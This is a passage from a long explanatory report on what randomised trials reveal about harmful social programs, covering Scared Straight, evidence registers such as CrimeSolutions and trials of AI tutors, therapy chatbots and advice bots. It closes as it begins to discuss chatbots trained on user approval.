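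This protects people from large harms that appear quickly. It would not have stopped the invented mentoring trial, where the increase in reoffending was not significant even at the end. It also does little when the program is over before the harm appears.

### Do people dislike experiments as such?

Some of the anger about Homebase may have come from a dislike of experiments, whatever they test. Michelle Meyer, Patrick Heck and colleagues investigated this in 2019 through 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a list of safety steps. Some participants judged a plan to print the steps on every doctor's badge, some judged a plan to hang them on posters, and some judged an experiment that randomly chose which version a patient's doctor used. People often found the experiment inappropriate even though they accepted either plan for everyone.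 The pattern appeared in nine areas, from health care to global poverty, and was as strong among people with more education as among those with less.

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn offered a simpler explanation in 2020. Suppose 20 percent of people dislike the badges and a different 20 percent dislike the posters. An experiment that uses both will then displease 40 percent, even if nobody objects to experiments themselves. In their six studies of companies' policies, people found an experiment no worse than the less acceptable policy it tested.

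Heck, Meyer and colleagues answered with five studies in which each of 1,955 participants judged both policies and the experiment comparing them. Many objected to the experiment while approving of both policies, so dislike of one of the policies can't explain their objection. It may still explain why other participants objected.

Nina Mazar and colleagues then reported in 2023 that the aversion to experiments did not generalise, because they had reproduced it with the original scenario but not with six modified versions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, objected that the new versions changed several things at once, such as asking for six ratings of each hospital instead of one. The aversion seems real in some situations, but nobody knows how common it is.

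These studies provide little evidence about whether the critics of Homebase were being inconsistent. Every patient in the hospital experiment gets one of two acceptable policies, while half the families in the Homebase trial were given a list of phone numbers. Someone can consistently approve of the hospital experiment and object to the Homebase trial.

### Objections that better design doesn't remove

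The economist Angus Deaton has complained that in American welfare experiments, richer and better-educated people usually experiment on poorer ones, often to save taxpayers money. The cases from New York, Georgia and California fit this description. An ethics board can make such an experiment safer, but it doesn't let poor people decide what to test. Tenants in the Bronx might have preferred a trial of higher rent subsidies. Letting poor people help choose the program before researchers design the trial would help more than a longer consent form.

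Trials can also affect people who never entered the lottery. Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested help with job hunting for young French graduates, randomly varying how many job seekers in each area were offered it. Some of the gains were jobs that would otherwise have gone to job seekers who were not offered help. In an ordinary trial, those losses would have inflated the program's measured benefit by making the control group's results worse. Homebase could have had a similar effect, since a family that keeps its flat leaves one fewer for somebody else, but the trial did not measure this.

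There are also questions that no lottery can answer. Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in 2018 that a trial's average result doesn't by itself show whether a program would work somewhere else. Homebase might prevent fewer shelter stays in a city with cheaper housing. A city also can't use a lottery among families to find out what would happen if it built 50,000 more flats, because the new flats would change rents for everyone. And people are owed some kinds of help whatever the measured effects. Even if a trial found that giving tenants a lawyer doesn't reduce evictions, tenants could still have a right to be heard properly before they lose their homes.

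## What happens to a program after a trial finds harm?

Evaluators who find that a program does harm can publish their results, but they seldom have the power to stop it. In the early 2000s, systematic reviews reported bad results for both debriefing and prison visits such as Scared Straight, and the evidence of harm was firmer for the visits. Yet clinical guidelines soon recommended against debriefing, while Scared Straight returned to television.

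NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for England's National Health Service, advised in 2005 that single-session debriefing for individuals "should not be routine practice". Its 2018 guideline reads, "Do not offer psychologically-focused debriefing for the prevention or treatment of PTSD." In 2010 a World Health Organization guideline group also advised against debriefing people after a recent trauma. For those in severe distress, it recommended psychological first aid, in which a helper offers comfort and practical assistance but doesn't press anyone to describe what happened.

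The 2018 wording is stronger than the evidence of harm supports, but a lack of benefit is enough reason for a health service to stop offering a treatment. Despite the guidelines, many fire and police services, especially in the United States, still hold group debriefing sessions like those Mitchell designed.

### Scared Straight after the trials

In January 2011 the A&E network began showing *Beyond Scared Straight*, a series about teenagers visiting jails and prisons. *Justice Department Discourages the Use of "Scared Straight" Programs*, from the Office of Juvenile Justice and Delinquency Prevention, describes the official response. Two senior Justice Department officials, Laurie Robinson and Jeff Slowikowski, wrote in *The Baltimore Sun* that such programs were ineffective and could harm young people. Maryland and California, two of the three states in the series, suspended their programs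 that month. The office refused to fund prison visits and warned that they might break a federal law against contact between young people in the court system and adult inmates.

The series continued for several years. Shortly before its last season, one episode drew 1.6 million viewers, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Parents also kept asking for the visits. In *Scared Straight Programs Remain Popular Among Parents Despite Warnings*, Yu quotes an officer at a Georgia sheriff's office who said that parents saw the visits as "a quick fix".

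Prison visits like those in Scared Straight still take place in 2026, but the people who run them tend to avoid that name. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Beyond the Bars* (2026) describes a monthly program in Athens, Georgia, for up to 14 children and their guardians. On one Saturday in May, 11 children aged 9 to 15 walked through a prison with their hands behind their backs, saw a solitary confinement cell and listened to a man serving 30 years. A nine-year-old cried and said afterwards that he wanted to be good to his mother. The reporter wrote that the program was not Scared Straight, because the sergeant in charge was stern but respectful.

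In Robeson County, North Carolina, 36 children aged 8 to 15 completed a three-day sheriff's program in July. The Border Belt Independent reports that they spent 30 minutes alone in jail cells, but the sergeant who led the program said it "was not designed or presented as a 'Scared Straight' program". The grandmother of one 12-year-old boy said he had been calmer and more helpful since.

The San Bernardino County Sheriff's Department's Juvenile Intervention Program takes teenagers to a jail and to the coroner's office. More than 4,000 have taken part since 2004, and the department says follow-ups found many had become productive members of society. The program doesn't accept teenagers who are on probation, have a pending criminal case, or have been in juvenile hall. This excludes most of the young people the federal law protects, but it also means many participants would probably have stayed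 out of trouble anyway, like the visitors in the 1978 film who had never offended.

Unlike the program at Rahway, all three of these programs include guidance for parents or lessons in making decisions, and the Athens organisers keep in touch with families. The old trials therefore can't show that the new versions do harm. But the reformatory tours in Michigan showed that a respectful tone doesn't guarantee safety. None of the three programs appears to have a control group. Athens police point out that aggravated assaults fell by 25 percent between 2021 and 2025, but crime fell across the country, and the city was running many other youth programs.

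### Who decides, who pays and who answers for it

Debriefing lost official support and prison visits survived probably because different people were in charge, since the strength of the evidence can't explain the difference. NICE advises a whole health service through committees that are used to reading trials. Sheriffs decide county by county, and most answer to voters, who may like a program that looks tough and are unlikely to read a systematic review.

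The federal government can refuse to pay for prison visits, but they are so cheap that this has little effect. The Robeson County sheriff spent about $2,800 of his own money, mostly on T-shirts and food. To stop him, officials would have needed a law they could enforce.

Clinicians who debrief a patient against the guidelines may have to justify this to an employer, a regulator or a court. Employers had adopted debriefing partly for fear of lawsuits, so the guidelines probably made offering it look riskier than withholding it. A sheriff's office faces less pressure. JJIE, a news site about juvenile justice, obtained a form that parents had to sign, releasing one office from liability, before their children could join its program. Even without such a form, a family could hardly prove that a visit had caused an arrest two years later.

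It also helped that clinicians had alternatives to offer, including effective therapies for people who developed PTSD. A mother whose son keeps getting suspended may have no alternative to the sheriff's program. In April 2025 the Justice Department, which had warned parents against prison visits, cancelled more than 370 grants. One had supported an alternative to those visits, the North Carolina Youth Violence Prevention Center, which runs parenting and school programs in Robeson County. The center lost $700,000 it had not yet spent.

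D.A.R.E. took a third course, keeping its name and police officers but replacing its lessons. Three cases are too few to test any of these explanations properly, but they suggest that a finding of harm has little effect unless it reaches someone who can stop the program and has a reason to.

### How CrimeSolutions rates a program

Evidence clearinghouses are meant to bring findings of harm to the people who choose programs. The US Justice Department's clearinghouse is CrimeSolutions, which the National Institute of Justice launched in 2011. Its *How We Rate Programs* explains the rating procedure it adopted in 2025.

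Staff search journals and databases for evaluations and discard those outside their field. To qualify, an evaluation must have a comparison group, measure at least one kind of behaviour and date from 2000 or later. A senior researcher picks the most rigorous studies and the outcomes to rate. At least two reviewers then score the studies on factors such as the research design and whether program staff delivered the program as planned. They calculate the size of each effect and combine similar measures into one average per outcome. About 2 percent of the articles reviewed have led to a rating.

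| Rating for an outcome | Average effect | Quality of the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Significant benefit | At least half are high quality and one has the top score |
| Promising | Significant benefit | Below that standard |
| Ineffective | Not significant | Same as for Effective |
| Negative Effects | Significant harm | Same as for Effective |

If slightly weaker studies find a benefit, the outcome can be rated Promising, but if they find harm, it doesn't qualify for any rating. A committee monitoring a trial, by contrast, would have good reason to require stronger evidence of benefit than of harm.

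The rules can also miss harm in other ways. The senior researcher chooses outcomes with the program's goals in mind, so an unexpected harm may not count. Studies that report results only for subgroups don't qualify. The date limit excludes all nine trials of prison visits. However, CrimeSolutions also uses reviews of many studies to rate general types of program, which it calls practices.

CrimeSolutions, which rates prison visits as a practice, labels them only Ineffective, even though the same profile reports that they raised the odds of offending by 47 percent. The summary makes the harm clear, but someone who reads only the label would conclude that the visits had no effect.

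### One label for useless and harmful

Until 2025, CrimeSolutions gave each program a single overall rating, based on one to three studies. Its *How We Rated Programs Prior to 2025* shows that a program could be rated Ineffective because a rigorous study found either no significant effect or significant harm. For years this rating was called "No Effects", which was wrong for a harmful program. Of the rated programs, 13 percent were Effective, 60 percent Promising and 27 percent Ineffective, but these figures don't show how many did harm.

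CrimeSolutions could give a program any of its three ratings based on a single study. It marks single-study ratings with an icon, which is a useful warning whether the study found benefit or harm.

The new ratings by outcome make harm easier to see, but few programs have them yet. Of the first 104 programs in the CrimeSolutions list, 26 have these ratings, and only one of the 26 has a rating of Negative Effects. These 104 are not a random sample, because the list puts programs with the new ratings first. The one program with a negative rating, a body-worn camera program for Australian police, received it for both use of force and complaints from the public. The rise in complaints may not be entirely bad, since people may complain more readily when they know there is a recording.

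The other 78 programs still have a single rating, and some did harm that the rating doesn't show. A program in Rhode Island held meetings with middle-school pupils to repair the harm done by misbehaviour. Its pupils were suspended more often than comparison pupils, but the program is rated Ineffective. In Phoenix, police officers with cameras drew fewer complaints but used force more often, and the program is rated Promising.

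### The Bronx Defenders' appeal

The single rating also angered people who thought their programs had succeeded. The Bronx Defenders gives poor defendants in New York a lawyer along with help for problems such as housing. An evaluation by the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania found that its approach reduced incarceration by 16 percent and shortened sentences by 24 percent. CrimeSolutions used the same study to rate the program "No Effects." The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence, reports that the program got this rating because the study found no significant effect on convictions or rearrests.

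Paul Heaton, one of the researchers, objected that letting more people out of jail without endangering the public is a success. He was right that the "No Effects" rating misdescribed the result. The researchers appealed, and in 2021 CrimeSolutions selected different outcomes and changed the rating to Promising, without new evidence.

The new rating describes the program better, but the way CrimeSolutions reached it is a concern, because raters who choose outcomes after seeing the results can make almost any program look good. Choosing time in jail was reasonable here, since it is an obvious outcome for a defence lawyer to try to change, but it would have been safer to choose it before the appeal.

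The Trace describes a similar dispute over a summer jobs program in Chicago. Sara Heller's trial found 43 percent fewer arrests for violent crime over 16 months, but CrimeSolutions rated the program "No Effects" because some of the results were not statistically significant. The economist Jennifer Doleac suggested labelling mixed evidence "more research needed". Rating each outcome separately partly answers these objections. The National Institute of Justice's *Moving CrimeSolutions Forward* reports that the institute held two sessions in 2024 to hear from critics and supporters.

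### Where other registers put the harm

The What Works Clearinghouse, run by the US Education Department, reviews teaching methods and school programs. Blueprints for Healthy Youth Development, at the University of Colorado Boulder, certifies programs for young people. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy calculates costs and benefits for the state's legislature. Britain has several such registers, including the College of Policing's *Crime reduction toolkit* and the Youth Endowment Fund's toolkit on violence among young people, described in *About the YEF Toolkit*.

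| Register | How it shows harm |
|---|---|
| What Works Clearinghouse | Negative ratings for particular outcomes |
| Blueprints | Not at all among its listings, which contain only certified programs |
| Washington State Institute | A loss in dollars per participant |
| College of Policing | Three grades, from "some rise" to "overall rise" in crime |
| Youth Endowment Fund | A "harmful" category |

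Blueprints won't certify a program with evidence of serious harm, which protects anyone who chooses from its list. But a school that can't find its own program there can't tell whether the program failed a trial, hurt pupils or never had a good evaluation. The Washington institute's method is better for persuading a legislator, because it estimates what an increase in crime costs taxpayers and victims. In 2004 the institute put the loss from Scared Straight at about $11,000 per participant, although the visits themselves cost very little.

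The College of Policing toolkit is the easiest to read. It covers about 80 kinds of intervention and lists an "overall rise" in crime for two of them, Scared Straight and imprisonment. Another six, including mentoring, are rated "overall reduction, some rises". According to the College's *EMMIE Scale*, this means they reduced crime overall but there is some evidence of an increase.

The College of Policing clearly warns that Scared Straight is harmful, but its page exaggerates the increase in reoffending by treating an odds ratio of 1.68 as a 68 percent higher rate among participants. The harm is still serious, but readers who notice the error might trust the rest of the page less.

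The British toolkits also differ on boot camps. The College of Policing calls the findings mixed, while the Youth Endowment Fund's toolkit rates boot camps as harmful, according to a chart from Partnership for Young London, a network of youth organisations. The Fund bases its rating on the average effect and shows its confidence in the evidence separately, so it may have counted an increase that the College considered too uncertain. "Mixed" is the better description because the average effect in Wilson and colleagues' review was so close to zero.

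### A list of harmful therapies

In 2007 Scott Lilienfeld published a provisional list of psychological treatments that could do harm. It included debriefing, Scared Straight, boot camps, D.A.R.E. and attachment therapies that physically restrain children. One of these attachment therapies killed a ten-year-old girl in Colorado in 2000. Lilienfeld argued that psychologists should look for harmful treatments before debating which of the good ones is best.

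The list drew attention to harm, which most registers did not, but it mixed very different kinds of evidence. Suffocating a child is clearly dangerous even without a controlled trial, while the case against D.A.R.E. depends on small differences between groups of pupils.

Critics of grief counselling for people who are mourning normally often repeated the claim that 38 percent of clients ended up worse off than they would have been without it. Dale Larson and William Hoyt traced this figure to an unpublished dissertation and found that the dissertation's method couldn't support the claim.

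In 2021 Alexander Williams, Yevgeny Botanov and colleagues re-examined the studies behind Lilienfeld's list. They checked whether the statistics were reported correctly, whether the studies were large enough and how strongly the results favoured harm over no effect. The evidence varied a good deal between treatments and was often ambiguous. The list is therefore better used as a reason to investigate a treatment than as proof that it does harm.

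### The cuts of 2025

A register is useful only while someone keeps it up to date. In February 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, cancelled 89 contracts at the Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research arm. The contracts, which the government valued at nearly $900 million, included work for the What Works Clearinghouse and trials already under way, such as one of extra help for pupils with disabilities who were preparing to leave school. Stopping a trial halfway to save money is particularly wasteful, because some pupils have already gone without the program and nobody learns whether it would have helped them.

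In March the department laid off most of the institute's staff. According to court filings that June, it had revived a contract to keep the clearinghouse's website running but had not revived one to produce new reviews. Teachers could still look up the old ratings, but they could not expect the clearinghouse to warn them about harmful programs tested since.

Wheeler (2025) reports in *I scraped the Crime solutions site* that CrimeSolutions, too, had recently lost its funding from the National Institute of Justice. Wheeler, a criminologist who had reviewed studies for the register, copied its roughly 800 ratings to a public website in case the government took them down. He had seen a contractor remove a forensic science centre's site, which had probably held more than 1,000 videos and pages, after the centre lost its federal funding.

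The CrimeSolutions pages remain online, with a notice that they are no longer updated and may be out of date. The site also has a disclaimer that it is not a complete list of programs to adopt or avoid. Most of the programs still have the old single rating, so the reform that would have separated harmful programs from useless ones is unfinished. A sheriff checking the site would not find the results of any new trial of prison visits like those in Athens.

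## What have trials of AI assistance found?

AI systems now do some of the work of social programs, such as tutoring pupils, advising people on their problems and consoling them. Most of the systems researchers have tested are chatbots built on large language models. Some trials found clear benefits. Others found no effect, harm on average, harm to some users, or a gain on one outcome but a loss on another.

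### Clear benefits

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,200 students in 55 classes on subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce them immediately or a term later. Some instructors built tutors that asked questions instead of giving answers, while others had students interview simulated people. Compared with earlier years, scores on supervised exams without AI improved by 0.32 standard deviations more in classes that had the tools than in classes still waiting for them (0.06 to 0.59).

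The interval includes both very small and large gains. The researchers also excluded some classes after random assignment, for instance if the exam had changed or allowed AI. An instructor who builds an AI tool may be more likely to rewrite the exam, so these exclusions could have made the groups less comparable. Instructors with tools also gave their courses extra thought, which might have helped students even without the AI. Course ratings did not rise along with the exam scores.

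An ordinary chatbot can help too. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI and gave that group access to OpenAI's GPT-4o. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the controls, who got 56.3 percent right. But more of the AI group broke the rules during that test, and excluding those who admitted it cut the difference nearly in half. On a test a week later, when nobody broke the rules, the AI group's lead was 3.9 points, with an interval from just below zero to about 8.

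The clearest success comes from breast cancer screening, with an AI system that analyzes scans rather than a chatbot. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported the full results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, the AI marked suspicious areas and assigned the riskier scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. The trial doesn't yet show that AI screening reduces deaths, but the outcomes it measured are much more closely tied to deaths than radiologists' opinions of the system would be.

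In 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues reported a benefit from Therabot, a therapy chatbot built on the open models Falcon and Llama 2 and trained on conversations that experts wrote. They tested it in a trial of 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Half used Therabot for four weeks and half went on a waiting list. After eight weeks, depression scores among participants with depression had fallen by 7.9 points in the Therabot group and 4.2 points in the waiting-list group.

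Dartmouth College, where the researchers work, announced a 51 percent fall in depression symptoms among Therabot users. That figure compares their symptoms before and after treatment, and the control group improved more than half as much without the chatbot. The difference between the groups is still large for a treatment of this kind. But staff monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if people used Therabot unsupervised. It also didn't compare the chatbot with a human therapist.

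### Better practice, worse learning

A chatbot can improve people's work while they use it but leave them less able to do the same work alone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this on American adults solving fraction problems. They gave a randomly chosen group access to OpenAI's GPT-5, which already had the answers, then removed it without warning for the last three problems.

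In their first experiment, the people who had used AI solved 57 percent of these problems and the controls solved 74 percent. Much of that gap may come from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 people with AI, because the chatbot could solve the problems for them. The control group therefore lost its weakest members, much as the cut of 1942 may have removed promising boys from Cabot's program.

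Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a second experiment with 667 people, this time using a test taken before anyone had AI to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank to 6 points (71 percent against 77), with an interval from about 1 to 12. People who had used AI also skipped slightly more problems, but the difference was not significant. The second experiment is good evidence that using a chatbot for 15 minutes can slightly worsen performance straight afterwards, but weak evidence that it reduces persistence, especially since participants earned nothing extra for correct answers.

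*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial of people learning a skill for work, run by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, an unfamiliar set of programming tools, with or without GPT-4o. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and then scored lower on a quiz taken without AI. InfoQ (2026) reports average scores of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the control group. The paper gives a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, with an implied confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points. The largest gap was in finding errors, perhaps because the control group had made more errors while learning and had to fix them.

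The best-known trial was in Turkish high schools in 2023. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes with nearly 1,000 pupils in total to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a redesigned tutor, or neither. Both AI systems used OpenAI's GPT-4. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than the controls but scored 17 percent lower on the test. Those with the tutor solved 127 percent more and did about as well as the controls on the test.

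The redesigned tutor avoided the harm but didn't improve learning. Unlike the ordinary chatbot, it gave hints instead of answers, and the researchers had supplied it with correct solutions and advice from teachers. GPT-4 often got these problems wrong by itself, so the trial can't show how much of the tutor's advantage over the chatbot came from withholding answers and how much from better explanations.

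The table gives all the results in standard deviations, to put them on the same scale. Each number is the AI group's lead over the control group on a test taken without AI.

| Learners | AI system | Difference | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students at 19 universities | Tools designed by instructors | 0.32 | Yes |
| 205 undergraduates, a week later | GPT-4o | 0.21 | No |
| 585 adults practising fractions | GPT-5 | −0.20 | Yes |
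| 52 programmers learning Trio | GPT-4o | −0.74 | Yes |
| Turkish pupils, ordinary chatbot | GPT-4 | −0.19 | Yes |
| Turkish pupils, redesigned tutor | GPT-4 | −0.01 | No |

These trials are not a representative sample. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (0.08 to 0.29). Many of those experiments tested specially designed tools, so the average is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots, but it suggests that the harm in Turkey is not the usual result.

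### Does it depend on who does the work?

The most popular explanation for the mixed results is that people learn when they ask a chatbot to explain something and don't learn when it does the work for them. In the Trio trial, the seven programmers who asked only about concepts averaged 65 percent on the quiz, while the four who had the AI write all their code averaged 39 percent. Among the people practising fractions, those who asked for hints later solved 76 percent of the problems, while those who mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent.

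These comparisons have a weakness, because people chose for themselves whether to ask for hints or answers. Liu and colleagues' data show how much this can matter. The 37 people who had access to the chatbot but said they didn't use it solved 89 percent of the problems, compared with 77 percent of the controls. An unused chatbot can't plausibly have taught them fractions, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with.

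Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly steer people towards one way of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six, including the Turkish trial. In four, learners steered towards working with the AI scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In the other two, steering made no clear difference. The explanation is therefore probably partly right, but telling students to use a chatbot well may not be enough.

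The time students spend on a task also matters. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI help with 26 who did not. Immediately afterwards, 48 percent of the students with AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85 percent of the others. But the students without AI had also worked longer, for an average of 24 minutes compared with 16. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same amount of time, which may be one reason why their students did no worse with AI.

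### Programmers who misjudged their speed

A 2025 trial by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down without their noticing. METR (2026) now thinks the tools probably make such programmers faster.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 programmers and 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. Most used Cursor, an editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The programmers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20 percent. In fact, tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2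 to 39 percent).

The programmers recorded their own times for every task and did similar tasks with and without AI, so they could have compared the two sets of times. Mentors can't make such a comparison because they see only the youths they mentor.

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers. Ten had taken part in an earlier trial, and their tasks now took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). For the new recruits, the reduction was 4 percent (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Neither result is statistically significant, and METR thinks both probably understate the benefit. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

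Later evidence points the same way. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that AI coding tools had more than doubled the research output of Anthropic's staff, who were merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. The estimate did not come from a trial, and it assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with it. Even so, the 2025 trial that found a slowdown is poor evidence about current tools. It remains a good example of skilled people misjudging how much a tool helped them, though it had only 16 participants.

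People sometimes judge accurately how AI affects their learning. Contractor and Reyes asked their students how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their scores on the later test. Students who had been allowed AI guessed 3.0 points, close to the measured 3.9, while students who had not been allowed it guessed 25.5. In the Trio trial, the programmers without AI correctly said they had learned more. But Knowledge at Wharton reports that in Turkey, pupils with AI overestimated how much they had learned.

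### Medical decisions

Andrew Bean and colleagues tested whether chatbots help the public decide what to do about symptoms. They gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical cases and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help, such as a family doctor or an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

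The models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time when the researchers gave them the full case descriptions. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time. They did worse than the controls at this and no better at choosing where to go for help. Participants often left out important details, and when a chatbot offered several possibilities, they didn't always pick the right one.

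The chatbots worsened one outcome on average and made no clear difference to the other. The participants weren't really ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully. But the trial shows that a model's score on medical questions is only a proxy for whether it helps patients, and in this case a very misleading one.

### Advice that people followed

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had 2,302 adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most were randomly assigned to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the controls discussed their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the controls. Participants reported following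 high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice.

Discussing a problem with the AI made no lasting difference to people's well-being. Straight after the conversation, they felt slightly worse than the controls, by 0.09 on the researchers' scale (0.03 to 0.15). By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04), which is good evidence against a large effect in either direction. The researchers also checked whether some people had been harmed despite the small average difference. Between 6 and 8 percent had developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, but the share was much the same in every group.

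People who followed the advice felt better than those who did not, but people in the control group who followed advice about their hobbies improved at least as much. Without that control group, the difference would have looked like a benefit of the advice. People who act on suggestions may be more ready to change something in their lives.

The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. The researchers used a filter to block potentially harmful replies, which 22 participants would otherwise have seen. People also use some judgment when AI gives them advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when the justification was poor.

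The effects of AI business advice depended on who received it. Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly assigned 640 small business owners in Kenya to either a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. Over five months, the adviser made no difference on average to sales and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15 to 20 percent, depending on the version of the paper, while those who had been struggling lost about 8 to 10 percent.

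This is the clearest sign in these trials that some users were harmed even though no average effect was detected. It is a subgroup effect and needs confirmation, particularly because it goes against the usual pattern. Shen and Tamkin note that less skilled workers tended to gain most from AI in studies of call centres, consulting, legal questions and writing. An early version of the Kenyan paper suggested that weaker owners had asked about harder problems, but that explanation came from reading their messages afterwards. A call centre worker also gets help with a narrow task, whereas a shopkeeper who asks how to attract customers may get a plausible suggestion that doesn't suit the shop.

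### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of chatbot companionship by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

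The finding that attracted the most attention was that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on it more. But the researchers did not assign how long people used it, so people whose loneliness was getting worse anyway may have turned to it more often. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't rule this out.

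The randomised comparisons found much smaller differences. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people with either voice scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than people with text. Those who discussed personal topics scored 0.03 points higher than those who chose freely, but were slightly less dependent on the chatbot. The researchers adjusted these figures for daily use, so they don't reflect random assignment alone. The assigned mode affected use, which averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice, so adjusting for it could introduce bias, as adjusting for later drug education could in the Illinois study of D.A.R.E.

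Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks of the trial. But everyone used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether either change was due to something else, such as the season. The trial therefore gives some evidence about which kind of chatbot is safer, but almost none about whether chatbots make people lonely.

### Short trials of older models

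Most of these trials were too short to detect harm that builds up slowly. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes, and Contractor and Reyes within a week. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. After pupils started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18 percent, but their monthly exam scores fell by 20 percent within six months. The full loss in entrance exam scores appeared only after about two years.

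This was not a randomised trial, and pupils may have turned to AI as they were losing interest in school. The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80 percent of users who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks on it, which suggests that AI did it for them. If the results are even partly right, a trial lasting one term would miss much of the harm. Some longer trials are under way. *Learning with Machines* (2026), a randomised trial of a learning tool in rural middle schools, was due to run from March to October 2026.

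AI companies have also since released much stronger models than GPT-4o or GPT-5. These should make fewer mistakes, which might help the public with medical decisions and struggling shopkeepers with their businesses, but they won't necessarily be better for learning. Liu and colleagues gave their chatbot the correct answers, so its mistakes can't explain why people did worse once they lost access to it. A model that can do more of a pupil's homework also leaves the pupil with less to practise.

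Few trials have tested the uses that worry people most, such as confiding in the same chatbot for a year or relying on it through a serious crisis. A single conversation with GPT-4o, or five minutes of use a day for a month, is a much weaker treatment. Most participants were also members of the general public rather than people in severe distress, who could be helped or harmed more.

Control groups are also becoming harder to find. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25 to 35 percent of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. METR had trouble recruiting programmers who would do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. If nearly everyone already uses a chatbot, researchers can still compare two versions of it, as they did in Turkey, but will find it much harder to learn whether people would have been better off with neither.

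## Can AI developers learn from users' approval whether they help?

AI companies constantly compare versions of their chatbots, often by assigning users to versions at random. But they mostly measure whether people like and use a version, which doesn't show whether it helps them.

Approval already shapes chatbots during training. Developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better, then use the choices to train a preference model, which predicts what people will like. The chatbot writes answers, the preference model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now use other training data too, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) say in *Who's in Charge?*, a study from Anthropic, that human feedback still plays a central role.

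When a new version of a chatbot is ready, developers run an A/B test, giving it to some users while others keep the old one. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes tests of every model update in which the main measures of success were how many people used the chatbot and how much they used it. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta measured engagement over seven days.

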